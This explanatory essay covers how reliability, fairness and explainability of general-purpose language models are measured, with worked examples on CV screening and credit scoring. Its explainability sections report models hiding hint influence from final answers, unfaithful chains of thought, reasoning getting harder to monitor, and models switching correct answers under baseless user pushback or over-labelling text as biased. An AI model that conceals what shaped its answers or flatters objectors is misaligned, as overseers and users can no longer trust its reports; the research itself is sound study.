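In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe the failures are). They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The results appear in Princeton University's *Comment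 on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which the researchers urge NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability. They call the findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Errors in the benchmarks also affected the results, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. On a corrected set of tasks, the predictability scores of almost all the agents rose.

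### Robustness when the output is text

For a classifier, robustness means that the output stays the same when the input changes in small or natural ways that should not matter, such as a few altered pixels in an image or a new CV template. The recruiting firm could test this by converting its 1,000 old CVs to another font and counting the verdicts that change. If 30 change, the classifier is stable for 97% of the CVs.

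The glossary of the AI 800-2 draft uses a different definition, also derived from ISO, in which a robust system maintains "its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Suppose 15 of the 30 changed verdicts go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 90%, so the classifier is robust by this definition, although 30 people's results depended on a font. A tester can easily check a classifier against both definitions, but they are hard to apply to a chatbot that writes paragraphs.

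The tester first has to decide which changes should not matter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists paraphrases, formatting changes, failures of the tools an agent uses, and mild shifts in conditions. However, small changes in wording can change the meaning of a request. If someone asking about a safe dose of a painkiller adds "I'm pregnant", the answer should change. The firm could list its harmless changes in advance, since fonts never change whether an applicant is qualified, but for open-ended requests somebody has to judge case by case whether two versions mean the same thing.

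Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that did not respond in time, but could fail or act differently when somebody reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Robustness is also defined relative to normal conditions, and there is no agreed normal way to phrase a request to a general-purpose model.

Deciding whether the output has changed is just as hard. Comparing the text itself would give the wrong result for two summaries that agree on every point but share almost no words, and for two that differ only by the word "not". Evaluators instead use a rubric, a list of criteria for marking answers, and often have another language model apply it. The International Network advises them to check these automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automating favours abilities that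 a machine can score easily over those that evaluators want to measure.

Stability is not always desirable either. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks which country produced the most rice in 2020, receives the correct answer, China, and objects that this seems wrong. A program that looks up the answer in a database would repeat it, but a language model may apologise and switch to India. A robust model should ignore this objection because it contains no evidence, but should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake.

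### The argument from open-ended output

Patro and colleagues trace these difficulties to one cause, which they call the degree of freedom in output. They define it as the maximum number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. A classifier with n classes has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The CV classifier therefore has one, since a CV not classed as "shortlist" must be classed as "reject". A program that predicts n separate numbers has n. A chatbot that follows fixed rules has none, because the rules determine every reply.

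Patro and colleagues contrast systems that have a narrow output with systems that generate text freely, whose range of possible outputs is large and not fixed in advance. A regulator can choose a measure for a narrow output, set a threshold and require every system to meet it. Free text is harder to evaluate in a standard way because many different outputs may be equally plausible, which makes evaluation subjective. Automatic scores that count the words an output shares with a reference answer measure only surface similarity, while human judges are expensive and do not always agree. Patro and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of measures can capture the risks of general-purpose systems, and that organisations need continuous monitoring with people involved.

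Open-ended output also changes how a system fails. In one example, a user writes a sentence in Kyrgyz about having liked a film, then asks in English where to find it again. An older statistical translator marks the Kyrgyz part as unknown and translates the rest. A neural translator may produce a fluent sentence with an invented film title and an invented streaming service. Both have failed, but the user can see only the first failure. Visible failures matter for robustness because they let a person step in.

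The argument is persuasive about marking but less so about general-purpose models as such. The formal results cover only the narrow systems. Patro and colleagues describe the possible free-text responses as "usually uncountably infinite", which is wrong because texts of finite length over a finite alphabet are countable, and with a length limit there are finitely many. More importantly, open-ended output is separate from the lack of a fixed task. The neural translator has one task and an open-ended output, while a general-purpose model that a recruiter has told to reply only "shortlist" or "reject" has, for that request, the same single degree of freedom as the classifier.

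Some open-ended output is easy to check. There are countless ways to write a program that sorts a list, but a tester can run any of them to see whether it works. Marking is hard when there is no accepted check, and a task with many possible answers can still have one. METR's latest tests are consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published them on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

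### Accuracy of the deployed system

One reply is that nobody needs to know a model's accuracy in general, because people use models in products, and for many products the share of each kind of question can be measured. Patro and colleagues propose starting from the application, and describe an assistant that answers employees' questions about pay, company policies and IT. Suppose half the questions in its logs concern pay, 30% leave and 20% IT, and it answers 95%, 90% and 70% of them correctly. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 88.5%. The company can look up the correct answers in its own documents. It can also specify which changes in the input should not affect the answer. For example, two employees with the same contract should get the same answer about leave however they phrase the question.

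Knowing the use also makes it easier to set the required level of accuracy. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. In the International Network's hiring example, one employer wants to avoid missing strong candidates and another wants to filter out unqualified ones. The CV classifier finds 80% of the suitable applicants, and about 73% of those it shortlists are suitable. Whether that is good enough depends on which employer is using it. Comparing error rates between men and women also requires a known group of applicants.

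Official testing programmes have moved some way towards this view. In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, an AI testing framework that evaluators can adapt to each application (NIST, 2026). According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and field tests in which people use the system in realistic situations. The field tests can reveal unforeseen effects.

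Some evidence suggests that testing a model on its own misleads people about how it performs once deployed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark results with OpenAI's data on its agents' real research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks that a machine can score. His evidence comes mostly from inside AI companies, though, and may not apply to other kinds of work.

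The reply does not work for every product. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is a deployed system, yet its users ask for almost anything. Its operator can average the model's results over last month's requests, but a clinic and a software company would each get a different figure from their own staff's questions. A deployer also has to choose a model before it has any logs, and its measurements may no longer hold once the provider updates the model. A developer could help by publishing success rates for many types of task without combining them into one score, so that each customer could apply its own weights. Models A and B would then have two figures each, and the clinic could see that B suits it better. This works only if the clinic's questions resemble the developer's medical questions, and the clinic would have to check that itself.

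## Fairness without a fixed user population

Both property lists require fairness but do not specify how to measure it. Researchers have proposed many measures. Two of the most common compare groups by how often a system selects their members and by how often it makes mistakes about them.

### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity requires a system to select the same share of every group. For groups A and B,

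selection gap = (people selected from A ÷ people in A) − (people selected from B ÷ people in B)

and parity holds when the gap is zero. Equalized odds also considers who deserved selection. It requires both of these rates to be the same for A and B:

true positive rate = suitable people selected ÷ all suitable people

false positive rate = unsuitable people selected ÷ all unsuitable people

A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The CV classifier shortlisted 85% of the suitable men and 72.5% of the suitable women, so it fails equal opportunity, with a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

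Equal error rates and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 50% of the women and 30% of the men who apply for a job are suitable. A classifier that never makes a mistake has equal error rates for both groups, but it selects 50% of the women and 30% of the men, which violates demographic parity.

Both measures require a decision to count, a set of groups to compare and a population for the denominators. Error rates also require a judgment about who was suitable. The recruiting firm has all of these, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not, because most requests, such as rewriting an email, don't involve selecting anyone, and the groups that matter differ from one use to the next.

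Whether a system meets a fairness metric can depend on the population, even if the system never changes. A rule that shortlists anyone with a degree satisfies demographic parity in a town where half the women and half the men have degrees. The same rule produces a 20-point gap in shortlisting rates if 60% of the women and 40% of the men have degrees.

### Two employers and one model

Suppose two employers screen applicants with the same model, and each selects women and men at the same rate.

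| | Women applying | Women selected | Men applying | Men selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Employer 2 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both together | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Each employer has a selection gap of zero, but the pooled gap is 24 points in favour of women, because most of the women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

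Error rates have the same problem. Suppose that half the women and half the men who apply to each employer are suitable, and that the model misses 10% of suitable applicants of either sex at employer 1 and 60% at employer 2. Across both employers, it misses 20% of the suitable women and 50% of the suitable men.

Pooling can also hide bias. If one employer selects 40% of women and 60% of men, another does the reverse, and each has 50 female and 50 male applicants, the pooled selection rate is 50% for both sexes.

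It is not obvious which figure the model's provider should report. The pooled gap correctly describes what happened to the 200 applicants, but it suggests a bias that neither employer would find. The two zero gaps are more informative, but to calculate them the provider must know which applications went to which employer. If employer 2 has fewer vacancies, that could explain the pooled gap without any bias in the model. But if the model is stricter about jobs that mostly men apply for, without anyone having asked it to be, the zero gaps would not show this, and only a comparison between the employers would reveal it.

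Even if the provider published each employer's rates and number of applicants, a third employer could not infer its own gap from them.

### The argument that a fair general-purpose model is impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair as existing technical frameworks define fairness. Researchers already knew that several fairness measures cannot all hold at once in realistic conditions. The paper makes the stronger claim that such a model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial measure, and that better data and testing methods would not change this.

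They begin with fairness through unawareness, which counts a system as fair if its input leaves out sensitive attributes such as sex. A lender can delete a column from a table, but a language model is trained on ordinary text, which reveals who people are both directly and indirectly. In one of their examples, a woman finds a trip to South America easy because she was raised in Portugal, and deleting the mention of Portugal would remove the explanation. The premise that language models can't meet this standard is convincing, but it matters little because unawareness is a poor standard even for the CV classifier. A firm that deletes every record of sex cannot compare the classifier's error rates for men and women.

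The premise about populations is more important. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be applied to. Fairness work on narrow systems avoids this problem by choosing a target population, such as the defendants in one court district. A general-purpose model has no target population, and nobody can derive one from its training text, which is not a list of people. The rule about degrees shows how a system can be fair in one town and unfair in the next. But fairness across all populations is a severe test. The model in the two-employer example is even-handed in both places where it is used, and the lack of a single population only prevents the provider from summarizing its fairness in one number.

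Other definitions of fairness have similar problems. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so it needs a measure of similarity, and a measure that suits lending will not suit medicine. Counterfactual fairness requires a system to give a person the same output it would have given if they had belonged to a different group. To check this, a tester must know what else about the person would have been different.

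Different uses can also require opposite behavior from a model. A lender may need it to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to consider sex and pregnancy. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in at least one use would leave the model of little use. Anthis and colleagues say that current methods cannot remove an attribute for one task while keeping it for others.

They add two arguments, one about combining models and one about the producers of content. Developers combine models, for example when a chatbot passes a request to an image generator, and two models that are each fair can form an unfair system. Some fairness rules for search engines protect content producers by giving them equal exposure. A chatbot that recommends coffee shops in San Francisco could follow such a rule, but if it explains how to roast coffee beans without sending the reader to any website, there is no exposure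 to divide among producers.

The argument Anthis and colleagues make is weaker than their title suggests. They acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties. Some of their premises are about what is logically possible, and others only about what is feasible today. Together, the premises make a strong case that no developer can certify a model as fair for every use, but they leave open whether a model can be fair in a particular use.

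### Judging fairness use by use

Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluation in specific contexts. An evaluation of hiring has a specific decision, groups to compare and a defined population, and the tester can also check whether the decisions are good. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) criticises most studies of hiring for measuring only whether groups have equal outcomes. A model that picked CVs at random would do well on that measure. The paper proposes testing models on pairs of candidates where the better choice is known.

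An audit can still go wrong by measuring scores instead of decisions. Suppose a model gives four men scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1, and four women 7 each. Both groups average 7, so comparing averages shows no bias. But if the employer interviews the three highest scorers, all three are men.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how often this matters. They had ten language models score CVs with names that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups, then simulated employers who took only the top candidates. The difference in average scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the selection gap. Another measure, the rank-biserial correlation, predicted the gap much better (0.86). It compares every possible pair of candidates from the two groups, and equals the share of pairs in which one group's candidate ranks higher minus the share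 in which that candidate ranks lower. In the example, the man ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. On a second task, essay grading, the difference in average scores worked well (0.89), probably because the scores were less skewed. The models were fairly small, but the problem with averages is arithmetical and would affect larger models too.

"Hiring" may also be too broad a category for a test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or sex, along with an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the bias nearly vanished. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap in interview rates for the open model Mistral Small from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial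 gaps of 6–9% when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its explanation never mentioned either. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so the figures may not hold for current products. But a provider that tests its model for "hiring" in general could easily miss a bias that one customer's prompt brings out. The recruiter with the chatbot would do better to run her own prompt on her old applications.

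Karvonen and Marks also partly answered the claim that an attribute can't be removed for one task only. They located the direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates male from female inputs, and another for race. During the hiring task, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups. Bias fell below 2.5% in every setting, and scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An operator could presumably use this method for hiring and turn it off for medical questions. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and the experiment covered only two races and two sexes.

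### Depiction and quality of service

Some forms of unfairness involve no selection at all. Researchers speak of representational harm when a system stereotypes or misrepresents a group. To measure it for gender and occupations, a tester can ask a model for many texts about nurses, carpenters and so on, and count how many feature a man or a woman. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, use three measures, each averaged over all occupations:

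- neutrality = the absolute difference between the male and female shares
- skew = the male share − the female share
- stereotype = the share that matches the occupation's majority sex − the share that does not

Suppose half the occupations on the list are mostly female and half mostly male. A model that always writes about female nurses and male carpenters scores 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. A model that writes only about women scores 1, −1 and 0 on the same measures, so it is less biased than the first model on stereotype but more biased on skew.

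These measures don't require a pool of applicants, but they do require a target distribution. Neutrality treats an even split as correct, but Anthis and colleagues note that it is an open question whether image results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of women and men or reflect the actual proportions. The right target also depends on the use, since one that suits an advertisement can be wrong for a history lesson. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of varied race and gender even when users specified historical settings in which almost all the soldiers and politicians were European men.

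Another approach is to test whether the model works equally well for everyone. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), language models perform worse on English slang and dialects, and the disparities are larger between languages, mainly because English dominates the training data. A developer can measure these gaps without knowing who its customers are. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly in English and 120 of the same questions in Kyrgyz. Because the questions are the same, the gap of 25 percentage points doesn't depend on what each group asks.

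Comparing a model's success rates for different groups of users, such as English and Kyrgyz speakers, is probably the fairness measure that best suits a general-purpose model, and it fits the European list's requirement for accessibility. But someone has to choose the test questions, and they may not be the ones Kyrgyz speakers care about. A developer could also close the gap by making the English answers worse, so the success rates themselves matter as well as the difference between them. Equal quality for users also doesn't protect the people they use the model to judge, such as job applicants.

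### Whether bias benchmarks predict bias in use

Developers mostly rely on standard bias benchmarks, often as one item in a wider test suite. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 questions about nine social categories. The answer options for each question are a member of a marginalised group, a member of another group, and "cannot be determined". When a question includes enough information for an answer, the bias score compares the model's accuracy when the right answer fits a stereotype with its accuracy when it does not. When it doesn't, the right answer is "cannot be determined", and the score reflects how often the model's wrong answers follow the stereotype. Google and Anthropic have presented lower BBQ scores as evidence that their models had become less biased.

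Lum and colleagues tested whether a short benchmark predicts bias in longer texts. The benchmark measured how likely a model was to continue phrases such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. They also had the models write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English, all about the same 40 occupations. They ranked seven models from least to most biased on each test. The rank correlations between the benchmark and the longer texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The longer tasks did not predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

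With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. It covered only gender and occupation, and the models are now old. But anyone who wants to use a benchmark instead of testing real uses has to show that the relationship exists, and this experiment provides no evidence that it does.

Later studies using other tests had similar results. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten methods to ten frontier models. The methods all detected bias, but their rankings agreed no more than would be expected by chance. Buyers who choose the model with the best fairness score may therefore be choosing more or less at random.

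The format of a bias test seems to affect its results more than its subject does. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks and found that bias benchmarks with similar designs ranked models similarly, whichever group they concerned. One fairness test, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more strongly related to knowledge tests than to other bias tests, and its relationship to the knowledge tests was negative. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that pairs of similar bias datasets agreed when the prompt asked the model to compare two groups. When the model judged each group separately, as a CV screener often does, the pairs agreed significantly in only a few cases.

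Models may also have learned to recognise questions about bias. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat identified bias in BBQ with high accuracy but also classified over 90% of unbiased content as biased. A model that labels nearly everything as biased can look fair on a test where the cautious answer is usually correct.

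*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven language models with people in four survey experiments, each with about 500 participants. Participants rated short descriptions of imaginary people, in which the researchers varied several attributes at once. Social scientists use this method because it makes the purpose of the survey less obvious, so people answer more candidly. It did not have this effect on the models. People in Germany felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated Syrians significantly higher than Poles or Ukrainians. Models tuned to follow instructions favoured marginalised groups when the description named them, but negative bias persisted in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group triggers polite behaviour that the models learned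 in tuning.

This may explain why even the direction of bias changes with the test. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, models tended to favour women when forced to choose between candidates, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, but followed male stereotypes when writing freely. An employer who used one model both to shortlist applicants and to write job advertisements could find that it favours women in the first task and stereotypes them in the second.

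## Explainability and transparency of large language models

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people can get "information about an AI system and its outputs", including its training data and who decided to deploy it. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". For someone refused a loan, the three correspond to asking what happened, how and why. A simple credit-scoring model can meet all three requirements, but it is hard to say what explainability and interpretability require of a chatbot.

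### A credit score and a written assessment

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 on this formula:

score = 70 + 2 × (years in current job) − 15 × (payments missed in the past year) − 0.5 × (percentage of income spent on debts)

An applicant has been in her job for three years, has missed one payment and spends 30% of her income on debts. She scores 70 + 6 − 15 − 15 = 46, and the bank refuses her.

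The bank can be transparent by publishing the formula and describing the past loans it used to derive the weights. The formula is a complete explanation of the score because there is no other mechanism. It also shows why the applicant was refused, and she can check the arithmetic herself. The missed payment lowered her score from 61 to 46, and paying off debts would have helped only if they had come down to 2% of her income. The score has a definite meaning, since the bank designed the formula to predict defaults and can look up how often borrowers who scored 46 failed to repay. Many banks use more complicated models, but they can still ask how much each item in the application changed the score.

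If a loan officer gives the same file to a chatbot and it writes three paragraphs advising against the loan, the bank could in principle list every calculation behind the text. That list would represent the mechanism exactly, but it would be useless as an explanation. The open models in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) have up to 685 billion parameters, the learned numbers that correspond to the weights in the formula, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to stand for missed payments.

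The officer's request for an explanation is also ambiguous. Explaining a score means accounting for one number, but the officer may want to know why the chatbot advised refusal, why it called the applicant's job insecure, or why it left out her savings. He can delete the missed payment from the file and try again, as with the formula, but much of the wording may also change. If the chatbot calls the applicant "high risk", the phrase does not correspond to any known default rate, because nobody designed the model to predict defaults.

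Three things might replace the missing formula: the reasons a model gives for its answer, the reasoning it writes before answering, and researchers' measurements of what happens inside the network.

### The reasons a model gives

The easiest method is to ask the chatbot why it advised refusal. It will usually give a fluent and relevant reply, but this is more text from the same network and may not describe the calculation that led to the advice. In the hiring experiments, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations left out the influence of race and sex.

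To test such accounts, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, so they add a known influence to the prompt. Young gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. For example, one hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, and another hid B in a tag labelled as the answer key. If a model chose C without the hint and B with it, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer.

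All 12 were reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. Young searched the working and the final answers separately for telltale words such as "professor". On average, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The figures were 93% and zero for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

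Young's experiment shows that a user who sees only the final answer will often not learn about something that changed it. It does not establish Young's suggestion that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they tell the user. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a brief final answer that leaves out the hint is incomplete rather than false. A keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion.

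### The reasoning a model writes first

A model's written working, or chain of thought, is a better candidate because it comes before the answer and can affect it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this working included a hint that had changed the answer. They added six kinds of hint, which Young later adapted, to questions from the same two benchmarks. According to Young's summary, the hint appeared in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that included it, so length does not indicate that the working discloses what affected the answer.

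Researchers call this proportion the faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose working mentions the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Young found 10,276 influenced answers. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the working acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

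These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. When Young rescored the same answers using a keyword search, with a panel of three other models for doubtful cases, instead of a single judge, the overall rate rose to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported 59%, and Young's two methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. Young attributes the gap with Chen and colleagues to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A regulator who required a faithfulness rate of 70% would therefore also have to specify the hints and the scoring method.

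The test is biased toward making models look less faithful than they are. A model may change its answer for an unrelated reason and choose B by chance. Young's rule would count that answer as influenced, even though the model had no influence to acknowledge.

Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. Chua and Evans gave several models the same test, and DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the cue far more often than a DeepSeek model without reasoning training (59% against 7%). They consider this promising for explainability but note that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, in 53.9% when it was attributed to the professor, and in 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. This matters for banks because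 an influence on a loan assessment is more likely to resemble the professor's opinion, for example a branch manager's view in the file, than a stolen answer key, and the models acknowledged the professor's opinion less often.

The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies on ordinary benchmarks. If a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also says yes when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its two chains of reasoning cannot be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

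Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be useful without perfectly mirroring the internal computation, as long as it gives a monitor enough information to spot unsafe behaviour. On this view, the bank could read the chain of thought to catch obvious faults, such as a reference to the applicant's religion, but the absence of such a reference would not show that religion had played no part. Even this limited use depends on how developers train their models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

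### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to find out how a network produces its output by examining the computation directly. The name is confusing because, in NIST's terms, this work is about explainability. One of the most detailed recent examples is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study published in July.

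A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a separate activation, or list of numbers, for every word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that estimates which words a given activation makes the model likely to write, either immediately or later on. For each layer they measured how a tiny change in the activation alters the activation at the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer. For an activation h,

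word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the model's table for converting final activations into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are a rough label for what the activation represents. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the activation tends to produce whatever the model is writing.

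The researchers gave Claude models sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To continue correctly, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though neither the sentence nor the answer contains that word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then replaced only the part of the activation that corresponds to "spider" with the part that corresponds to "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

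Across 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "ant" pattern simply contains a bit of "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. The model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

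Swapping a concept inside a language model's network comes closer to the explanation a credit-scoring formula provides than anything the model writes about itself. With the formula, an auditor can remove a missed payment and recalculate the score to see how much it mattered. Similarly, an auditor might find "unemployed" in the activations of a bank's chatbot, replace it with "employed" and see whether the advice changes.

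The method has large gaps, though. The patterns that the lens picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns the J-space and compare them to the small part of a person's mental activity that is available for deliberate thought. Anthropic's accompanying article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of someone who can describe a shopping plan but not the brain circuits that adjust her posture. Much of a language model's work also bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish.

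The lens showed the word "Spanish" in both tasks, although only one of the answers depended on it. An auditor who only read the words would therefore sometimes think a word had influenced the answer when it had not. The auditor has to carry out the swap to check whether it did.

Suppressing all of the J-space reduced the model's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider to almost zero, but barely affected multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification, in which the model labels a text as positive or negative. Sorting loan files into "approve" and "refuse" may be closer to sentiment classification than to the spider question, and if so the lens could miss most of what decides the outcome. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, unless researchers extend it.

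The study also helps to explain why a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable. A model can apparently report on only a small part of its own processing. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to think of an item from a given category, such as a sport or a country, and then altered its internal representation of that item to represent a different one. When they altered only the J-space part, the replacement was among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials. When they altered the rest, which contains about 93% of the variation, this happened in 5% of trials.

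When the J-space was suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If they are right, the written steps are part of the computation for problems that take several steps. This may be less true of multiple-choice questions with hints, which a model can often answer without writing any steps. A loan assessment could resemble either kind of problem.

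If the bank rents a closed model over the internet, it can do none of this, because only the developer can inspect and alter the activations.

### Documentation duties in the AI Act

EU law requires much less than a representation of the mechanism. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. The instructions must describe features that help to explain the output only "where applicable". The provider of a credit formula could write such instructions easily. If a bank turns a general chatbot into a credit-assessment system, it becomes the provider and must write them for a model that it did not train.

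Under Article 86, people can also ask the deployer of most systems listed in Annex III to explain a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns the bank's decision rather than the network's calculation, so the bank may be able to comply by saying what its officer relied on and how far he followed the chatbot's advice.

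Article 50 requires a simpler kind of transparency, whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-detectable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when text published to inform the public about matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers can learn from these disclosures that AI generated a text, but not why it produced that text.

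Article 53 sets out the documents that providers of general-purpose models must prepare, each for a different audience:

- Regulators can request technical documentation on the model's architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training process, data, computing power, energy consumption and test results.
- Companies that build the model into their products receive a description of its capabilities and limitations, so that they can meet their own duties.
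- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the documentation for regulators and customers unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the training summary.

The Commission issued a template for that summary in July 2025. Providers use it to report the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped internet domains, and whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. Large companies list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. The summary could help a newspaper find out whether a developer scraped its website, but it would not show the loan applicant where the chatbot learned to associate her occupation with unpaid debts. NIST suggests attributing a system's decisions to subsets of its training data, which would be closer to what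 she needs, but the Act does not require it.

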